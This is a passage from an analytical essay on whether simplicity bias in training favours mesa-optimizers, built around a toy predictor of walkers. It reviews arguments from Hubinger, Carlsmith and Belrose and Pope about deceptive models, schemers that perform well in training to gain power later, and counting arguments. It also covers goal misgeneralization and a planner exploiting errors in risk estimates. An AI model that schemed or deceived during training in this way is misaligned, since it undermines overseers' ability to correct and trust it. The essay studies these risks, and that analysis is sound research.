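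Only the written word carries a result from the model's last layer back to its first. Later passes can also read the activations from earlier words, but each layer has access only to what the layers below it computed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the written word carries at most 16.6 bits per pass. This is enough to name a crossing, which takes 6.64 bits, but a calculation with many intermediate results needs a lot of text. Writing does not help with problems that have no succinct policy unless the text becomes impractically long.

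When a model plans by writing out a calculation, its weights may contain only a habit of writing the next line. The planner is the network and the text together, so a search for a complete planner within a single pass of the network could miss it.

A predictor can use this method only if it can write before it predicts. During ordinary training on text, a language model has to assign probabilities to the next word in a single pass, without private notes. If the record contains only the walkers' turns, the model has to do all the planning within its layers. If the walkers also wrote down how they chose their routes, the model can learn the steps one at a time, and even a shallow network might predict the final turn. But it then needs extra bits to encode the walkers' notes.

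Writing a list also takes time. At two words per entry, a full list for one destination takes 200 passes, while looking up a habit takes one. Writing a separate list for each of 1,000 walkers takes 200,000 passes. But a list gives the distance from every crossing, so walkers with the same destination can share it. If the walkers have only 5 destinations among them, 5 lists are enough, and writing them takes 1,000 passes, not counting the final predictions.

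*Scalable Approaches for a Theory of Many Minds* addresses a similar problem, predicting a very large number of interacting agents with a fixed amount of computation. It treats this largely as a question of which parameters the agents should share. Its proposed model processes the agents' situations together and predicts their actions jointly, so it can use correlations between them. For instance, walkers who all slow down for the same crowd are easier to predict together, because a planner that handles each walker separately would miss the connection.

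## What simplicity bias implies about mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues argue that simplicity bias favours mesa-optimizers because search is a compressed form of a complicated policy. Training only has to encode how to search for the policy, which may take far fewer bits than the policy itself. The argument has four premises:

- Good performance requires a complex policy.
- A program that searches is the shortest description of that policy.
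- Training prefers short descriptions.
- Training can reach the searching program through a series of small changes.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that simplicity bias doesn't favor search on every task. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so search has nothing to compress. Learning random labels takes a very complex policy, but they have no common structure that would allow a shorter description.

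Predicting many agents usually requires a complex policy, but not all of the complexity comes from goals. For example, a predictor of conversations in the town would have to store people's names, because planning cannot produce them.

### The maze example in bits

In Hubinger and colleagues' main example, a program receives a maze and has to output a path from start to finish. Suppose each junction on the path offers two ways forward, so that listing the turns takes one bit per junction. A search routine that takes 1,420 bits, as in the town example, is then shorter than the list for any path with more than 1,420 junctions. If each path has 100 junctions, the routine is shorter than separate lists once there are 15 mazes. Strong enough pressure for short descriptions could therefore produce a program that solves every maze, even if training used only one long maze.

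The example works because the maze is part of the input. If the program had to store an irregular maze, the map would take more bits than a list of turns for the single path through it.

A short program for mazes may not need to compare plans either. If all the walls connect to the outer wall, anyone can find the exit by keeping one hand on the wall. A program could follow this rule on the maze in its input, delete the dead ends and output the remaining path. Whether this counts as search is debatable, since the program tries passages until one leads out. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

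*Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, an openly speculative online essay, makes a stronger claim about compression. Its thought experiment has 1,000 agents, each trained on a different game, and a manager that chooses the right agent for each. A single agent trained on all 1,000 games would be a compressed summary of this group. The agents' methods differ from game to game, but they all win. The essay concludes that the summary must be a system that chooses actions because they lead to winning.

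However, the agents may share much more than the goal of winning. Capturing undefended pieces helps in many games, for example, and a shared library could store that habit once. A system that can win any game also needs each game's rules. Unless the input includes them, the system must store 1,000 sets of rules or infer them from play.

The essay's main evidence is a network trained on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Researchers could interpret only one of its layers, which located objects such as coins and buzzsaws. Their positions varied between levels, while the rules stayed the same. This suggests that variety encourages reusable features, although the features found here only detected objects and did no planning.

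### Whether training can reach a planner

Gradient descent changes a network in small steps that mostly have to reduce the loss, so it may never find a planner if a partial planner doesn't improve predictions. Hubinger and colleagues think this could be a serious obstacle, because much of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves.

The town's simple planner is a fairly easy case because each step that training adds improves it. But if a greedy rule already predicts 80 of the 100 turns for each destination, a planner can improve only the other 20. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments with Markov chains, the relative speed of learning affected which method a network used. Similarly, even if a planner is the shortest description, a network could end up using a heuristic that training finds sooner.

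### Penalties on running time

The effect of a time penalty depends heavily on its form. In the town, the planner makes about 12,000 comparisons per prediction (30 steps of 400), while the heuristic needs only a few operations. With 100 walkers and 100 destinations, the planner's description is 1,000 bits shorter than the heuristic's. A penalty of a twelfth of a bit per operation would cancel this advantage. A penalty equal to the logarithm of the running time would add only about 14 bits to the planner's total, which leaves most of the advantage intact.

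Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers can be a mesa-optimizer. But they warn that if mesa-optimizers do form, a time penalty could give them the wrong objective. Working out which actions serve a distant objective takes time, which training can save by building in a *proxy*, an easier objective that usually leads to the same actions. In their example, evolution selects for spreading genes, but a child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts. If the child cared only about spreading its genes, it would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

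### Minimal circuits

Hubinger examined a related conjecture in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). A *deceptive* model performs well in training only because this serves some other objective, and stops when it no longer needs to. Such a model has to keep checking whether training is over, which takes extra computation. Paul Christiano, who mentored the research, had conjectured that the fastest program for a task would have no room for this. Hubinger argues that it might. He represents the fastest program by the *minimal circuit*, the smallest one that reaches a given level of performance, and makes two assumptions:

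- For some set of tasks, the minimal circuit uses machine learning. It takes training examples as input, searches for a model that fits them and then runs that model. One such task might be "classify this image, given these labelled images".
- For at least one task in the set, the model it finds is deceptive. This could happen if the search prefers simple models and the simplest ones are deceptive.

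He then combines all the tasks into one. Each attempt at the combined task begins in one of the original tasks and stays there. A circuit reaches the required average on the combined task exactly when it does so on the original set, so both have the same minimal circuit. Whenever an attempt begins in the bad task, this circuit finds and runs a deceptive model. So there is a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

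According to the argument, the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest model, because a time penalty limits the circuit as a whole, but nothing makes the circuit apply the same penalty to the models it trains.

A commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't use the assumption about search or any particular property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other property of a circuit's behaviour. The formal step shows only that we can treat a set of tasks as one task, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the assumptions are plausible.

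Another commenter doubted that a minimal circuit would learn at all, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write down the solution, whereas the fastest circuit could have it built in. Hubinger replied that a table of solutions grows with the number of tasks while a learning algorithm doesn't. For a large enough set of tasks, such as finding the minimum of any convex function, he expected something like gradient descent to be fastest. The commenter agreed that a table can't cover infinitely many inputs, but expected a combination of good heuristics to be faster than search.

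In a town of 100 crossings, the minimal circuit would not contain the simple planner. A crossing and a destination take 7 bits each, and a circuit of about 13,000 gates can compute any rule that turns those 14 bits into one of four moves. The planner makes 12,000 comparisons between pairs of five-bit distances. Each comparison depends on ten bits, so it takes at least nine two-input gates, and all of them together take at least 108,000. A much larger town could reverse this result, because the number of combinations of crossing and destination grows with the square of the number of crossings, while the planner's work grows more slowly as long as trips stay fairly direct.

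### What "simple" means for a trained network

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, criticizes discussions of simplicity bias for not defining "simple". Hubinger usually uses the word to mean that a network's algorithm would be a short program if rewritten in a language such as Python. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm, because their number is limited and an algorithm that needs fewer leaves more for improving performance in other ways.

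For 100 walkers with 100 destinations, these two measures favour different descriptions if the network has to store a separate copy of each planning step:

| Description | Program length in bits | Bits stored in the network | Operations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2,264 | 13,864 | about 12,000 |
| Goal-conditioned heuristic | 3,264 | 3,264 | a few |
| Separate habit tables | 20,000 | 20,000 | one or two |

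The planner is the shortest program, but it takes more than four times as much storage in the network as the heuristic.

Training often includes an explicit penalty on the *norm* of the parameters, usually the sum of their squares. This can favour using more parameters. One connection with weight 1 adds 1 to the sum. Ten connections with weight 0.1, each reading an identical copy of the signal, have the same effect but add only 0.1. All 30 copies of a planning step still add to the penalty, but we can't convert that amount into bits without knowing how large the weights have to be.

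Another measure of simplicity is the share of parameter settings that produce a given function. If randomly chosen weights produce a function with probability 2⁻ᵇ, we can assign it a complexity of b bits. Mingard and colleagues, whose work Carlsmith discusses, found that random networks tend to compute functions with highly compressible outputs. These functions had binary inputs and a single binary output, so they were much simpler than a predictor of walkers.

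A related theorem states that a function's probability is at most about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Carlsmith suspects that this result is not very informative, because we can always give short codes to whatever a probability distribution makes likely. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so a function with a short program can still be extremely rare among random networks. For example, if a network needs 30 separate copies of a 400-bit step, all 12,000 bits have to be right by chance. By contrast, if 1,000 different heuristics of equal length all predict well, together they are as likely as one heuristic that is 10 bits shorter.

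"Simple" can also mean smooth. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, note that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. The greedy rule is fairly smooth because it usually gives the same turn for neighbouring destinations. A planner is less smooth because closing one bridge can reverse the best turn at many crossings. In a later discussion, Belrose said she "would be shocked" if networks' simplicity bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

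The experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues give program length more support than that, because program length helped predict when networks would start to memorize. But the networks penalized long programs only weakly, and the experiments compared two programs, neither of which was a planner. In the town, program length is the only one of these measures that clearly favours the planner.

### Goals as inputs and mesa-objectives

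Suppose training nevertheless produces a predictor with a planner inside. In a program that solves mazes, the planner's goal of reaching the exit determines which path the program outputs, and that goal is a mesa-objective. In a predictor of walkers, the planner may look for a route to the bakery for one walker and to the station for the next, but the predictor doesn't choose its output probabilities to get anyone to either place. One reader of Hubinger and colleagues' paper similarly distinguished a model that contains an optimizer from a model that is one.

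The compression argument therefore supports mesa-objectives more strongly in reinforcement learning, Hubinger and colleagues' main concern, than in prediction. A network trained by reinforcement learning outputs actions, so a single objective can replace thousands of bits of policy. A predictor already has to represent a separate goal for each agent in the data, and adding a goal of its own replaces none of them.

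Suppose we give the 2,264-bit predictor a goal, such as keeping people away from the station. The station takes 6.64 bits to specify, and we allow another 23 bits for instructions on how the goal affects its outputs, which brings the total to 2,294 bits. If the predictions stay the same, the extra 30 bits save nothing. Under a prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit, the version with the goal would be about a billion times less likely. If the goal changes the predictions, it will usually make them worse, because the walkers don't share it.

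A fixed goal could be worth the bits needed to describe it if it lowered the loss. For example, a predictor with little time might choose which routes to examine by how much each is likely to improve its predictions. The predictor would then have an objective of its own, though a narrow one that concerns only its use of computation.

A fixed goal can also replace other parts of the description without being a mesa-objective. If 95 per cent of walkers head for the station, storing it as the default destination reduces the average number of bits needed to specify a walker's goal from 6.64 to 0.62. But this default is information about the walkers, and the predictor still doesn't choose its outputs to get people to the station.

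Even a system that does choose outputs by an internal objective may not pursue that objective beyond that choice. Belrose and Pope imagine hospital software that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, then chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk of a malpractice lawsuit. If the number of plans increases, they expect the software to choose plans that exploit errors in the risk estimates, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room instead of operating. They don't expect it to start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits.

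### Reusing the planner for another goal

The extra goal takes only 30 bits in this example because the predictor already has a planner. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that because people often optimize, a system that predicts them has to reason about optimization and could probably use the same machinery to optimize for itself. They add that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, with motives of its own.

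A commenter objected that this passage mixes two meanings of "human modelling". In the first, a system might model people as part of its surroundings and use the same planner to pursue a separate goal. In the second, the whole system might become a human-like reasoner with human-like goals, because that is a good way to reproduce what people do. Someone replied that the argument about human-like reasoners was speculative, but more plausible for distinctly human tasks, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction.

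A predictor of one walker comes closest to such a reasoner. It can store one destination permanently and always output the turn that leads there, so the predictor's goal differs little from the walker's. But for one walker, a habit table is far shorter than a planner. With enough walkers the planner becomes shorter, but its goal then has to change from one walker to the next.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically how an agent can use a model of itself to predict others. Its ideal agents give more probability to worlds with shorter descriptions. If two agents have similar programs, a joint description includes the shared parts only once, so the ideal agents expect others to resemble them. In the town, a walker who uses a planner could also use it to predict other walkers. However, the paper starts with agents that already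 act and pursue rewards, so its result doesn't show that a system trained only to predict would develop a goal.

A predictor might also predict well as a means to some other end. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this kind of deception requires a model to have an objective that extends beyond its next parameter update, to know that training selects it for a particular kind of performance, and to expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Such a model would try to predict accurately during training whatever its final goal was, so the loss might not penalize that goal.

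In a deceptive predictor, the objective could replace the part of the model that turns the planner's results into predictions, since the model could infer that it should predict well. But that part is probably very short, so replacing it would save few bits. The reasoning also takes time and requires information about the model's training. That information doesn't help predict walkers, but a language model may learn it anyway from text about AI.

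Carlsmith also doubts that gradient descent could easily turn an ordinary model into a deceptive one, because each small change would have to improve performance. If the model benefits only once it has both a complete long-term goal and the complete reasoning that leads from that goal to good performance, gradient descent may never move in that direction. But he doesn't think we can rely on this obstacle, since a network with very many parameters may have some gradual route to deception.

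### Counting arguments

If many different goals would lead a model to perform well in training, training might be likely to produce a wrong one. Carlsmith examines this argument for *schemers*, models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. To perform well in training, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as the one its developers intended. A schemer's long-term goal can be almost anything, including paperclips, staples or happiness. According to the *strict counting argument*, training will probably produce a schemer because more of the goals that lead to good performance are schemers' goals.

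Carlsmith rejects this inference because it assumes training is equally likely to choose any of these models. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every other model, 100 more steps of gradient descent could cancel the difference, provided each step halved the remaining possibilities. He gives some weight to a *hazy counting argument*, which is only that there seem to be many ways to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to rule it out. He also thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning schemers need probably outweighs the advantage of their simpler goals, though both effects may be small.

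Belrose and Pope reject both versions because the same reasoning would show that networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so an enormous number of functions fit the 992 examples, and almost all of them get nearly every other sum wrong. Yet trained networks do learn to add. Networks can also learn functions that generalize badly. Other researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to do badly on new images, and found networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on other images. These networks were often close in parameter space to ones that generalize well.

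Counting functions gives the wrong answer because it ignores description length. A complete table of sums takes about 1.4 billion bits, while a program for addition is very short. A prior that favours short programs can therefore assign more probability to addition than to all the bad tables combined.

Several people in the later discussion defended a version of the counting argument that weights goals by simplicity. One commenter argued that counting and simplicity are equivalent, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value. This version favors schemers only if the machinery for scheming takes fewer bits to specify than the intended goal. Suppose a network stores its goal in 300 bits and only one setting of those bits gives the intended goal, so a share of 2⁻³⁰⁰ of all settings has it. Suppose also that a network with the machinery for scheming performs well whatever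 its goal. If that machinery requires 100 other bits to have particular values, schemers make up a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and are 2²⁰⁰ times as common as networks with the intended goal. If it requires 400 bits, networks with the intended goal are 2¹⁰⁰ times as common as schemers.

The disagreement is then about whether the intended goal or the machinery for scheming takes more bits. The same commenter argued that we shouldn't count the machinery when discussing very powerful AI, because we are already assuming it can plan ahead and deceive. He accepted that the extra running time counts against schemers, though perhaps only slightly.

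Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks will keep a goal separate from the machinery that pursues it. This separation is wasteful, because a system that can pursue any goal has to retain information that its current goal doesn't need. Their objection is reasonable for a network trained on one task, but weaker for a predictor of many agents, which has to use the same planner with many goals. Even so, the predictor infers those goals from the agents' behaviour, so we can't treat them as goals chosen at random for the predictor itself.

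*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) discusses the common claim that only a tiny fraction of a superintelligent system's possible goals are compatible with human survival. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such claims to creationist arguments that a working protein is too rare among possible proteins to have arisen by chance. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent samples at random from the possibilities. But the comparison doesn't show which goal training will favour when several goals produce the same behaviour on the training data.

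One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited a CoinRun experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in about 2 per cent of training episodes was enough to correct this. Many stranger rules would also have fitted the new data, but the network learned the intended one.

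The predictor of walkers needs little besides the planner and the walkers' goals to behave as intended. If connecting the planner to the outputs takes 20 bits, scheming would have to take fewer than 20 extra bits to be more common by this count. That seems unlikely for a system that has seen only walks. A language model trained on stories about deception may already have most of what scheming requires, but nobody has measured how many extra bits either behaviour would take in such a model.
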